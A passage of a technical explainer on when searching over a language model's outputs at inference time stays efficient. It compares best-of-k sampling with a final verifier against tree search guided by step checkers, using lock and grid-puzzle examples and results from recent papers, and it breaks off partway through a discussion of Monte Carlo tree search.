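# When searching for a language model's answer at inference time is efficient: checkable steps versus a check on the finished answer

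## Samples, steps and checkers: the setting and the question

Inference-time search can get better results from a language model without retraining it. A program runs the model many times on one problem and looks for a correct answer among the outputs. The method suits problems where a computer can check a finished answer quickly and reliably, as a proof checker does with a formal proof. But being able to check answers quickly doesn't mean the model will produce a correct one in a few attempts, just as being able to test a combination on a lock quickly doesn't mean you'll find the right one in a few tries.

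A lock with six wheels of ten digits each has 1,000,000 possible combinations, and a person who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, they can set the wheels one at a time in at most 60 tries. Either way, pulling the shackle is a quick and perfect check on a finished combination. The saving comes entirely from the click, which lets the person confirm one wheel while the other five are still wrong.

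The example comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which describes a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each and credits the idea to D. P. Simon. A blind search takes fifty billion billion tries on average, while a search guided by a click at each correct setting takes 500. Simon had human problem solving in mind: someone hunting for a proof tries different paths and uses signs of progress to choose which to push further. He added in a footnote that the safe may exaggerate the saving, since it treats all settings as equally likely. The same caution applies to language models, because a model puts far more probability on some answers than on others. On an easy problem, a handful of runs may be enough without signs of progress to guide the search.

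For harder problems, the important thing is how fast the number of tries grows. A seventh wheel raises it to ten million on the silent lock and to 70 on the clicking one. With twenty wheels, the clicking lock needs at most 200 tries, while the silent lock has $10^{20}$ combinations, which would take about three thousand years to try at a billion per second. The number of tries is *polynomial* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The clicking lock's $10n$ is polynomial, while the silent lock's $10^n$ is *exponential* because $n$ is in the exponent. A polynomial search can still take too long, but an exponential one becomes impractical after a modest increase in $n$. The question is what a problem needs, besides a good check on finished answers, for a search with a language model to stay polynomial.

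### The generator and two ways to search

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program around it draws one at random, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, starts from this random draw to explain why ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the program always takes the most probable token. (Commercial services vary their answers slightly even then, because the rounding of the arithmetic depends on how many requests a server is handling.)

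The theory of search depends on very little about the model. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the model as a black box that takes a piece of text and returns a random next token. In this role the model is the *generator* (some papers say *proposer*). It supplies random complete answers or random next steps, where a step can be a single token, a line of a proof or an edit to a program.

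*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes all the texts that a model could write from one prompt as a tree. The prompt is the root, the partial answers are the branching points and the finished answers are the leaves. One run of the model is one walk from root to leaf. Extra computation can lengthen a single walk, as when a model "thinks" longer before it answers. Search instead compares alternatives, and there are two main ways to do that.

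*Best-of-k* draws $k$ complete answers (leaves) independently, and a selector keeps one. The selector may be a verifier that accepts or rejects, a second model that gives scores, or a vote for the most common answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studies the method with up to 10,000 samples per problem and separates the chance that some sample is correct from the ability to pick it out. Proof checkers and unit tests can do the picking. The runs share no information, so the five-hundredth starts from the same prompt with the same probabilities as the first and may well repeat an earlier mistake. On the silent lock, this amounts to spinning all six wheels at random for each try, which takes a million tries on average, about twice as many as working through the combinations in order.

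*Tree search* compares partial answers. The program keeps a list of unfinished answers, picks one, asks the generator for several possible next steps, scores the results and drops the poor ones. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial answers at each stage. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring one, and Monte Carlo tree search also explores branches it has seldom visited. Programs often score a partial answer by *rollout*, in which the generator completes it at random several times and the program counts how often the result is correct. Some methods also backtrack, erasing the last few tokens when a partial answer looks hopeless. All these methods depend on the scores, and Hariri and colleagues warn that once the program has dropped every partial answer leading to a correct finished answer, no later computation can recover that answer.

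### A puzzle with six empty cells

The rest of the vocabulary fits on a very small puzzle. Each row and each column of a three-by-three grid must contain the digits 1, 2 and 3 once. The top row is already there:

```
1 2 3
_ _ _
_ _ _
```

Suppose the generator fills the six empty cells in reading order and draws each digit with equal probability. A real model would do better, but this assumption makes the arithmetic easier.

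The *final verifier* is a fast procedure that reports whether a finished answer is correct and gives no information about unfinished ones. Here it checks the rows and columns of a full grid. A final verifier is *callable* if the search may use it while running, and *hidden* if it is used only for scoring afterwards. The proof checker Lean is normally callable. Software tests can be either. Brown and colleagues treat the unit tests of SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real GitHub programming issues, as an automatic verifier for picking out correct samples. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, use a related collection, SWE-bench Verified, but keep its held-out tests from the selector until scoring, so the selector must choose an answer without knowing whether any candidate is correct.

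A *valid partial answer* is one that can still be completed to a correct answer. If the second row begins 2 3, the grid is valid, because the rows 2 3 1 and 3 1 2 will complete it. If the second row begins 2 1, the grid is invalid, because the last cell of that row needs a 3 and its column already has one. Yet no row or column contains a repeated digit at that point. Validity can be hard to see because it depends on completions that haven't been written yet.

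The *rank* is a whole number that measures the remaining distance to a finished answer. In the puzzle it is the number of empty cells, so it starts at 6 and ends at 0. A *sound step* keeps the partial answer valid and lowers the rank. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call such a step "progressing-sound". Erasing a correct digit keeps the grid valid but raises the rank, so a search that only had to stay valid could write and erase digits forever without finishing. Six sound steps always complete this puzzle. In programming the rank is harder to identify. After a sound edit, some patch that passes the hidden tests is still reachable and is closer than before.

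*Coverage* is the probability that the generator produces a sound step or, for whole answers, a correct answer. At the first empty cell both 2 and 3 are sound, so coverage is 2/3. From then on exactly one digit is right in each cell, and coverage is 1/3. For the grid as a whole it is

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^5=\frac{2}{729},$$

or about one grid in 365. Decent coverage at every step is therefore compatible with very poor coverage of whole answers. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, make the same point with a ratio that compares how often an ideal sampler and the actual model would choose something: a ratio of 2 at each of $H$ steps can multiply to $2^H$ over the whole sequence. In their usage a large number is bad news. Brown and colleagues use the word coverage for something else again, the share of a benchmark's problems for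 which at least one sample is correct.

A *step checker* judges a step or a partial answer before the answer is finished. For the puzzle, the obvious step checker rejects any digit that is already in the same row or column. It would reject a 1 in the first empty cell but accept the fatal 1 after the 2. A slightly better checker also rejects any digit that leaves some empty cell with no possible digit. On this grid, it catches every unsound step, including the fatal 1.

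With the better rule, the program can draw digits for one cell until the checker accepts one, then move to the next cell. Botta and colleagues call this procedure tokenwise rejection sampling when the steps are single tokens. It takes 16.5 draws on average to fill the grid (1.5 for the first cell and 3 for each of the others). If the program instead checks only full grids, with the same puzzle and final verifier, it needs about 365 grids of six digits on average, or nearly 2,200 draws.

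Papers use several names for step checkers, and sometimes use the same name for different things. Botta and colleagues define a "process verifier" as an ideal device that determines, without error, whether a partial text can still be completed. For Rohatgi and colleagues, a process verifier estimates a number; it is typically learned from data and makes mistakes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues split the job between critics, which accept or reject a single step, and comparators, which choose between two steps. Hariri and colleagues also apply the word "sound" to checks, meaning that a check never rejects a partial answer that could have been completed correctly. The simple row-and-column rule is sound in this sense, but it still lets an unsound step through.

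The *edge* of a step checker measures how much it helps. For a critic, it is the probability of rejecting an unsound step. For a comparator, it is the probability of favouring the sound one of two steps, minus one half, so a comparator that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.1. *Local identifiability* is the condition that, at every partial answer the search can reach, there are fast step checkers whose edge shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial as problems get larger. Repeated checks can make up for an edge that shrinks this slowly.

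Requiring a step checker to work at every point of the puzzle is demanding. The simple rule works at most points, but when the second row begins with a 2, it is no help in rejecting a 1 in the next cell, even if it is repeated a thousand times. The rule with look-ahead fixes this. On larger puzzles, however, looking one cell ahead can miss deeper dead ends, and a fast final verifier does not guarantee that a fast step checker exists.

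### The locally identifiable core

The phrase "locally identifiable core of a task" comes from the first version (13 May 2026) of *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models* by Sunkaraneni and colleagues. Boosting is a classical machine-learning technique that combines many predictors, each slightly better than chance, into a strong one. The paper applies this idea to committees of language-model calls that propose, criticise and compare steps. Its efficiency theorem gives a polynomial bound on the computation such a committee needs. Appendix B states that the theorem applies to a task's locally identifiable core, not to every task that has a final verifier.

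They did not define "core" formally. The nearest formal object in that version is Definition 3, which describes a family of tasks they call "committee-decomposable". Given this definition and the theorem's conditions, the core is best understood as the part of a task where local identifiability holds, coverage is adequate and the number of steps is bounded.

If four of a lock's six wheels click at the right digit and two are silent, the four clicking wheels are the core. They take at most 40 tries, and the silent pair takes at most another 100. Each extra clicking wheel adds at most ten tries, while each extra silent wheel multiplies the tries for the silent wheels by ten. *Agentic Systems as Boosting* (Galanti, 2026), a plain-language account by a co-author of the paper, describes a checker for steps as "stronger than final-answer verification", because the task has to divide in a way that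 exposes useful checks.

The later version of the paper, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, restates the limit as four reasons efficient search can fail: sound steps may be exponentially rare, the edge may shrink too quickly as problems grow, the path to an answer may be too long, or the step checks may take too much computation. Sunkaraneni and colleagues add that an efficient check on finished answers does not, on its own, rule out any of these.

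## What best-of-k costs when only finished answers are checked

Suppose the generator writes a correct complete answer with probability $p$, and a callable final verifier recognises correct answers without error. Best-of-k then repeats one experiment until it succeeds. The runs are independent, so the first $k$ samples all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The search always needs a first sample, needs a second with probability $1-p$, a third with probability $(1-p)^2$, and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of samples:

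$$1+(1-p)+(1-p)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{p}.$$

The average makes a poor budget, because for small $p$ a search that stops after $1/p$ samples still fails about 37% of the time. To keep the failure probability below some $\delta$, note that $1-p\le e^{-p}$, so $k$ samples all fail with probability at most $e^{-pk}$. This is no more than $\delta$ once

$$k\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

For a 95% chance of success, $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the budget is three times the average. The small grid puzzle, which took about 365 random grids on average, needs about 1,090. Raising the chance from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies the budget by less than five, so the budget depends almost entirely on $p$.

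### How p shrinks with length

Suppose an answer has $H$ steps, every step must be right, and the generator gets each one right with probability $s$ when the earlier ones are right. Then a complete answer is right with probability $p=s^H$, and a faster verifier doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to find one. With 50 steps at $s=0.9$, $p$ is about 0.005, so finding a right answer takes 194 samples on average, and a 95% chance of success takes 581. Doubling the steps to 100 squares the average, to about 37,600. With 50 steps at $s=0.5$, the average is about $10^{15}$ samples, which would take 36 years to generate at a million complete answers per second.

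Real answers can have a higher chance of being correct, because a proof may have many correct versions and a later step may repair an earlier mistake. $p$ is therefore the total probability of all the correct answers. A better model also helps a great deal. If each step is right 98.6% of the time, a 50-step answer is right half the time, but a 500-step answer needs 99.86% accuracy per step for the same odds.

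$p$ can be small even for tasks that look easy. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". A program can check this instantly, but only 6 of 10,000 samples passed, so finding one that passes would take about 1,700 samples on average. Each sample had to be 32 tokens long, and a 79% chance of getting each token right would give the same $p$.

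*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports a harder case, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, generated 200 solutions to one problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. One solution reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. With only one success, $p$ could be anywhere from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36. A majority vote would pick the wrong answer here, and drawing more samples would make that more certain. Zhao and colleagues instead had the model score its own solutions, and the correct one scored highest. The $1/p$ law holds only if the selector can recognise a rare correct answer, as a proof checker can.

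### Coverage of whole answers and of single steps

Some tasks grade answers on a scale. To include them, Rohatgi and colleagues compare the model's distribution over answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with a target distribution $\pi^*$ that gives more weight to answers with high scores. When the verifier only accepts or rejects, the target is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. Their *sequence-level coverage coefficient* is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any complete answer $y$:

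$$C_{\mathrm{seq}}=\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

With an accept-or-reject verifier, restricting the distribution to correct answers divides the probability of each one by $p$, so $C_{\mathrm{seq}}$ is exactly $1/p$. For graded answers, the equivalent of best-of-k is to sample complete answers and accept each with probability proportional to its weight. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the number of samples required is proportional to $C_{\mathrm{seq}}$, up to logarithmic factors.

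The *action-level coverage coefficient* makes the same comparison for one step at a time, where $y_h$ is step $h$ and $y_{1:h-1}$ stands for the steps before it:

$$C_{\mathrm{act}}=\max_{h,\,y_{1:h}}\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})}.$$

The ratio for a complete answer is the product of its $H$ step ratios. Suppose the only correct answer is a secret string of $H$ bits and the model flips a fair coin for each bit. The target assigns probability 1 to the correct bit and the model assigns it 1/2, so every step ratio is 2 and the ratio for the whole string is $2^H$. For the grid puzzle, the coefficients are 3 for single steps and 364.5 for whole grids.

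A search that could draw each step from the target would need a number of draws roughly proportional to $C_{\mathrm{act}}\times H$. For a secret string of 50 bits, that is about 100 draws instead of $10^{15}$ complete strings. But the search would need to know how likely each partial answer is to end up correct if the model completes it at random. For the secret string, this means knowing whether the bits so far are right. A final verifier doesn't provide this information, and Rohatgi and colleagues point out that computing it is typically intractable.

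They also prove that no better way of using complete samples avoids the need for many checks. In their construction, the model picks uniformly among all strings of $H$ bits, and the correct strings are a random set that makes up a share $p$ of them. An algorithm that checks at most $1/(4p)$ strings has at most a one-in-four chance of finding a correct one. If it finds none, every check is a rejection, as it would be if no string were correct, so the algorithm cannot use the results to direct its output towards the correct set. But the target distribution puts more than 90% of its probability on that set, so any algorithm that gets close to the target must make a number of checks proportional to $1/p$. The proof covers algorithms that draw and check complete answers, so tree search needs a separate argument.

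A callable final verifier is enough on its own when $p$ is at least one over a polynomial in the problem's size $n$. If $p$ is at least $1/n^2$, for example, a problem of size 100 takes at most 10,000 samples on average, and doubling the size multiplies that limit by four. When every step of an answer must be right, this means the model's error rate per step must fall almost as fast as the answers get longer. To keep $p$ near $1/H^2$ for an answer with $H$ steps, the error rate can be about 9% at 100 steps but only about 1.4% at 1,000.

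The verifier also has to be very reliable when $p$ is small. If $p$ is 0.005 and the verifier accepts 1% of incorrect answers, it accepts about two wrong answers for every right one.

### Blind spots

On some problems, a generator may have no chance of success at all. Pick a problem at random from a collection, and let $q$ be the probability that one sample solves it. The probability that $k$ samples all miss is the average of $(1-q)^k$ over the collection. Sunkaraneni and colleagues split this average into two parts:

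$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)^k\big]=\underbrace{P(q=0)}_{B}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)^k\,\mathbf{1}\{q>0\}\big]}_{R_k}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{q>0\}$ equals 1 for problems the generator can solve and 0 for problems it can't. The first part, $B$, is the *blind-spot floor*. It comes from the problems with $q=0$, where $(1-q)^k$ is 1 for every $k$, so more samples don't reduce it.

The second part, $R_k$, approaches 0 as $k$ grows. For any small threshold $t > 0$, solvable problems with $q$ below $t$ contribute at most their share of the collection, and the remaining solvable problems contribute at most $(1-t)^k$. The share below the threshold approaches 0 as $t$ does, because every solvable problem has a fixed $q$ above 0. So a small enough $t$ makes that share negligible, and with $t$ fixed, a large enough $k$ makes $(1-t)^k$ negligible too.

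How fast this happens depends on how many problems have a tiny $q$. If every solvable problem has $q$ of at least some $\tau$, then $R_k\le e^{-\tau k}$, which falls exponentially. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also treat the case where difficulty has no such limit. In their Proposition 5, the share of problems with $0<q\le t$ is at most $Ct^a$ for small $t$, where $C$ and $a$ are positive constants. They set the threshold at $t=a\ln k/k$, so that problems above it contribute at most $e^{-kt}=k^{-a}$. For large $k$ this gives

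$$R_k\le C\left(\frac{a\ln k}{k}\right)^a+k^{-a}.$$

When $a$ is small, many problems are nearly impossible and the decline is slow.

In practice it is hard to tell a blind spot from a very small $q$. If 80 of 100 problems have $q=0.3$, 15 have $q=0.01$ and 5 have $q=0$, about 23 will still be unsolved on average after 8 samples per problem. About 10 will be unsolved after 100 samples, and only the 5 blind spots after 1,000. The number of failures at any finite $k$ is therefore only an upper limit on the floor.

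Sampling settings can make $q$ exactly zero. Top-p sampling, a common option, discards the least likely tokens at each position, so an answer that needs one of them can't be generated. Without this cut-off, a language model normally gives every token some probability, but $q=10^{-15}$ is effectively zero for any practical search. Adding a second generator lowers the floor only if it can solve problems that the first can't.

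### How the share of solved problems grows

For any one problem, the probability that all $k$ attempts fail falls exponentially with $k$. Across a benchmark, however, the share of unsolved problems often falls much more slowly, as a power law $k^{-\alpha}$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true, using Brown and colleagues' samples from Pythia, an older family of open models, on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Each problem followed an exponential curve, but the average followed a power law because some problems had extremely small success probabilities.

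After $k$ samples, the search has probably solved the problems with $p$ well above $1/k$ and missed those with $p$ well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with $p$ below $1/k$. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. If the density of problems near $p=0$ is $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$, then for large $k$ the unsolved share is approximately

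$$\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,c\,p^{\alpha-1}\,dp=c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma(\alpha)$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $k$. Knowing the density removes the logarithm from the bound in Proposition 5. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the converse as well: under mild conditions, a power law in the average can arise only from a density of this form.

Meir and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with up to 100 attempts at each. If that trend continued, halving the unsolved share would take nearly 8 times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth almost 900 times as many. When Schaeffer and colleagues call such curves polynomial, they mean in the number of samples on a fixed set of problems. The curves don't show whether the samples needed for one problem grow polynomially with its size.

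Sunkaraneni and colleagues report how often at least one sample was correct on several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Generator | One sample | Several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1% | 83.6% (8) |
| MATH, levels 4–5 | Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 75.0% (8) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 79.0% (8) |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.2% | 81.0% (5) |
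| miniF2F-hard (formal proofs) | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 19.5% | 32.3% (5) |

The curves differ a good deal in shape. On GSM-Plus, the share of problems solved rose from 49.1% to 63.6%, 75.0% and 83.6% as $k$ went from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, so each doubling removed about three in ten of the remaining failures. On SWE-bench Verified, going from 8 to 16 samples raised the share only from 79.0% to 79.2%, one more task out of 500. The remaining tasks may be ones the model can never solve, but a group of tasks that it solves once in a thousand samples would give nearly the same result.

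Stronger models also fail some tasks on every attempt. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, four frontier models each had 5 to 8 tasks that they never fully passed. Anthropic's Opus passed 6 tasks every time, 8 never and 11 some of the time. Eight failed attempts at a task are weak evidence that a model can't solve it, since a model with a 30% chance of passing on each attempt would still fail all eight about 6% of the time.

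The power law also affects how to divide a budget among many problems. If a program samples each problem until it solves it, the average number of attempts per problem is the average of $1/p$. For the density above, that average is infinite when $\alpha$ is below 1. In a real benchmark without blind spots, the average is finite, but the few hardest problems account for most of it.

Meir and colleagues propose giving every unsolved problem one attempt per round and dropping each problem once it is solved. They prove that this is the best way to allocate independent attempts when the program doesn't know in advance which problems are hard. On SWE-bench Lite, this method solved as many issues as working through them one at a time, with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts, because it left the hard problems until last. A problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt still takes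 $1/p$ attempts on average.

### When each check is expensive

So far we have counted only samples, but running a large test suite can take more compute than generating a program. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies searches that also have a fallible score for each complete answer, which takes little compute. Generating and scoring an answer costs $c_{\mathrm{rew}}$, and each call to the final verifier costs $c_{\mathrm{ver}}$. The search stops when the verifier accepts an answer.

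Suppose first that the search knows how likely an answer with score $r$ is to pass, and call that probability $h(r)$. Let $J$ be the expected cost of carrying on with the best possible policy. Verifying an answer costs $c_{\mathrm{ver}}$ and, with probability $h(r)$, saves the remaining cost $J$. The check is therefore worth making when $h(r)$ is above the threshold $\tau=c_{\mathrm{ver}}/J$. At the optimum, the expected net saving from one more sample equals its cost, which determines the threshold:

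$$c_{\mathrm{ver}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{h(R)-\tau,\,0\}\big]=\tau\,c_{\mathrm{rew}},$$

where $R$ is the score of a random answer.

Take $p=0.005$, a generation cost of 1 and a verification cost of 10. With a useless score, the search has to verify every answer. It needs 200 samples on average, each with a cost of 11, so the expected cost is 2,200. Now suppose the score picks out a tenth of the answers, including all the correct ones. The search verifies only those, and the expected cost drops to 400, half of which comes from generating the 200 samples. A score on complete answers can save verifier calls, but the search still has to generate a correct answer, so the expected cost is never below $c_{\mathrm{rew}}/p$.

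In practice, $h$ is unknown, so the algorithm ADAP starts with a small budget, verifies the highest-scoring answers, and moves to progressively larger budgets if none passes. If higher scores never mean a lower chance of passing, its expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy chosen with full knowledge of $h$ and the distribution of scores. Some such assumption is necessary, because if correct answers could have any score, every policy would have a worst case in which its cost is at least $c_{\mathrm{ver}}/(4c_{\mathrm{rew}})$ times the optimum.

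The factor of 154 is a worst-case guarantee, and ADAP did much better in experiments that counted each verifier call as ten samples. Dughmi and colleagues compared ADAP with the smallest fixed budget that solved every problem, chosen with hindsight. The fixed budget's total was 2.5 times ADAP's on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, and 5.1 times ADAP's on LiveCodeBench.

These comparisons include only problems with at least one correct answer among the samples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 512 solutions to each of 60 HMMT problems, and only 27 problems had a correct one. Some of the other 33 may be solvable with more samples, since a problem with $p=0.005$ yields no correct answer in 512 attempts about 8% of the time. Others may be blind spots, on which ADAP would generate and verify forever.

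## Why branching does not help when the only signal comes at the end

In best-of-k, a failed attempt provides no information except that it failed. Tree search could do better by abandoning a bad answer after three steps instead of thirty, but only if the program can identify bad beginnings. To test this, suppose the secret string from the last section has 20 bits, so there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 candidates, and the program can call the final verifier.

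### Where the scores come from

Suppose a tree search has just extended 0110 to 01100 and 01101. It uses their scores to decide which one to pursue, drop or return to later, so the scores must provide some information about the secret.

The final verifier can't score either of these unfinished strings. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, survey what programs use instead. Some train a second model to score partial answers or have the language model score its own. Others use only the outcomes of finished answers and give partial answers little or no reward. Without a step checker, the program can use only rollouts and the probabilities that the generator assigns to its steps.

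### One correct leaf among many

Suppose exactly one of $N=2^D$ leaves is correct, all are equally likely, and the program may choose each leaf to check in the light of every earlier result. Take a program that makes no random choices. Until it succeeds, every result is a rejection, so its next choice depends only on how many checks it has already made. Its whole strategy amounts to a list of leaves that someone could have written down in advance. The correct leaf is equally likely to be in any position on that list, so the average number of checks is at least

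$$\frac{1+2+\dots+N}{N}=\frac{N+1}{2},$$

and exactly that if the list has no repeats. A program that does make random choices is in effect picking one of these lists at random, so its average can't be lower.

For the 20-bit string this comes to about 524,000 checks, half as many as best-of-k needs. Failed checks provide almost no information about which branch to prefer. If 1,000 strings that begin with 0 have all failed, the probability that the secret begins with 1 has risen from 50% to 50.05%.

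A tree saves some generation because strings with the same beginning can share those tokens. But every new leaf needs at least one new token, while an independent sample needs $D$, so sharing can't save more than a factor of $D$. On the 20-bit string, independent sampling generates about 21 million tokens on average, and a program that walks through the tree branch by branch, without repeats, generates about one million. If the string were five bits longer, the tree walk would generate more than 21 million tokens too. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar comparison for a single target at depth $d$. A program goes through about $2^{d+1}$ partial answers if it lists them in order and about $d\,2^d$ if it samples.

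### Following the generator's probabilities

Real generators give some answers higher probability than others, and a tree search can use those probabilities. Levin tree search, an algorithm by Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, scores each partial answer by dividing its length by its probability, and always extends the one with the lowest score. They prove that it reaches a correct answer of length $d$ and probability $\pi$ after at most $d/\pi$ extensions.

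The proof is short. Let $c=d/\pi$. When the program reaches the correct answer, everything it has extended has a cost of at most $c$. So if the explored tree has end points with lengths $d_i$ and probabilities $\pi_i$, each $d_i$ is at most $c\,\pi_i$. The tree has no more nodes than the sum of these lengths, and the probabilities of separate end points add up to at most 1, so

$$\text{nodes}\le\sum_i d_i\le c\sum_i\pi_i\le c=\frac{d}{\pi}.$$

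With a single correct answer, this bound equals the average number of tokens that best-of-k generates.

Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, show that no search can improve much on this bound for every tree. Their tree splits at the root into several long chains, and chain $i$ has probability $\pi_i$. Let a search run for a while and reach depth $d_i$ on each chain. Now put the correct answer just beyond the point it has reached on the chain where $d_i/\pi_i$ is smallest, and call that chain's values $d^*$ and $\pi^*$. The search has already done

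$$\sum_i d_i\ge\sum_i\pi_i\,\frac{d^*}{\pi^*}=\frac{d^*}{\pi^*}$$

steps of work without finding the answer. This is a worst case, built separately for each search.

Branching can also take far more computation than sampling when a problem has many correct answers. If about a million of the $2^{30}$ strings of 30 bits are correct, scattered at random, a fair-coin generator finds one after about 1,000 samples, or about 31,000 tokens. Levin tree search would first extend all the shorter strings, about a billion of them, because it ranks each one ahead of every finished string.

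### A secret inside the generator

In the hidden-leaf argument, only the verifier can recognise the secret. Botta and colleagues prove a similar bound (Theorem 1) for a task where anyone can do the final check by hand and the secret is in the generator.

The answer must be a string of $D$ bits with an even number of 1s, and it must be a string that the generator could produce. The generator hides a secret string of $D-1$ bits. Given any text shorter than that, it returns a fair coin flip. Given $D-1$ bits that differ from the secret, it always returns the last bit that makes the number of 1s odd. Only after the secret itself does it return the bit that makes the number even. With $D=3$ and the secret 10, for example, it behaves like this:

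| First two bits | Last bit | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 3 |

The only acceptable answer is 101. An algorithm that knows all these rules but not the secret has to find the secret by calling the generator. Calls with shorter texts are useless, because the reply is a coin flip whatever the secret is. A call with $D-1$ wrong bits returns a bit that the algorithm could have computed itself, so the call rules out only that string, and the algorithm has to try the leaves one by one.

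Theorem 1 gives a lower bound of $2^{D-1}$ on the expected number of calls, which is about twice the correct value. There are $2^{D-1}$ possible secrets, and an algorithm that tries them in random order finds the secret after $(2^{D-1}+1)/2$ calls on average. For $D=3$ that is 2.5 calls, while the theorem gives 4. The theorem's figure is right for an algorithm that tries the strings in a fixed order and reaches the secret last, which is the case Botta and colleagues use to explain the proof. The corrected bound is about $2^{D-2}$, which is still exponential in $D$.

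Even Botta and colleagues' ideal process verifier wouldn't help here, because every unfinished string can still be completed to have an even number of 1s.

The theorem depends heavily on the condition that the generator could produce the answer. Without it, a row of zeros would pass. Someone who wants a theorem proved doesn't care whether a particular model could have written the proof, so the hidden-leaf bound is more relevant for such tasks. Botta and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that language models often behave unpredictably on long, improbable texts, and that finding out what a model does on such texts takes many calls.

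Late feedback can be just as inefficient in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step decision problem with $d$ unknown reward parameters. Learning from only the total reward takes a number of trials exponential in $d$, while learning from a reward after each step takes roughly $d^2$.

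### What rollouts can measure

Once the first bit of the 20-bit string is chosen, a rollout fills in the other 19 at random. It succeeds with probability $2^{-19}$, or 1 in 524,288, if the first bit is right, and with probability 0 if it is wrong. The two branches differ, but the program needs an average of about half a million rollouts from the right one to get one success.

For mathematics and logic problems, Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rollouts as typical. If the program runs 128 rollouts from the correct first bit, it has about a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting even one success. Otherwise both branches score zero, and the program must choose between them at random.

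Rollouts become more useful near the end of the string. Once the first 13 bits are right, a random completion succeeds 1 time in 128, and 128 rollouts include a success about 63% of the time. But the program gets those 13 bits right only by luck, once in 8,192 tries, so the search still takes about 8,192 × 128 = $2^{20}$ rollouts.

The program can identify the right first bit only after a rollout succeeds, and that rollout already contains the whole secret. With a callable verifier that only accepts or rejects, scoring branches by rollout is therefore best-of-k with extra record-keeping. If the verifier is hidden, the program can't use it to score the rollouts.

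### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search repeats these rollouts and uses their results to decide where to go next. Each trial starts at the root and follows the most promising steps down the tree. At the end, the program adds the reward to the running average of every node along the path. The best-known rule for choosing steps, UCT, picks the child $i$ with the highest value of

$$X_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n_i}},$$

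where $X_i$ is the child's average reward so far, $n_i$ is the number of visits to it and $m$ is the number of visits to its parent. The second term is a bonus for children that the program has seldom visited.

On the 20-bit string, every $X_i$ is 0 until the program finds the secret, so the bonus alone determines which child the program visits. The bonus is larger for the child with fewer visits, so the program alternates between 0 and 1 at every branching point. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues describe this as reverting to uniform search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, uses a related rule that multiplies the bonus by the probability of the step. If all the rewards are 0, its visits become roughly proportional to those probabilities, as they would be with plain sampling.

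UCT is guaranteed to eventually settle on the best branch, but Orseau and Lelis note that such guarantees are rarely meaningful when the reward stays at 0 until the search finds a solution.

Rewards that point the wrong way can make UCT much slower than uniform search. Coquelin and Munos (2014), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, a paper first presented in 2007, study a tree with one long path and an exit at every step. If the path has 20 steps, leaving at the first step pays 0.95, leaving at the second pays 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Staying on the path to the end pays 1. Until the program has seen that 1, the path always looks worse than the nearest exit by at least 0.05, and only the bonus can make up the difference. For a path of $D$ steps, this requires

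$$m\ge e^{\,n/(2D^2)},$$

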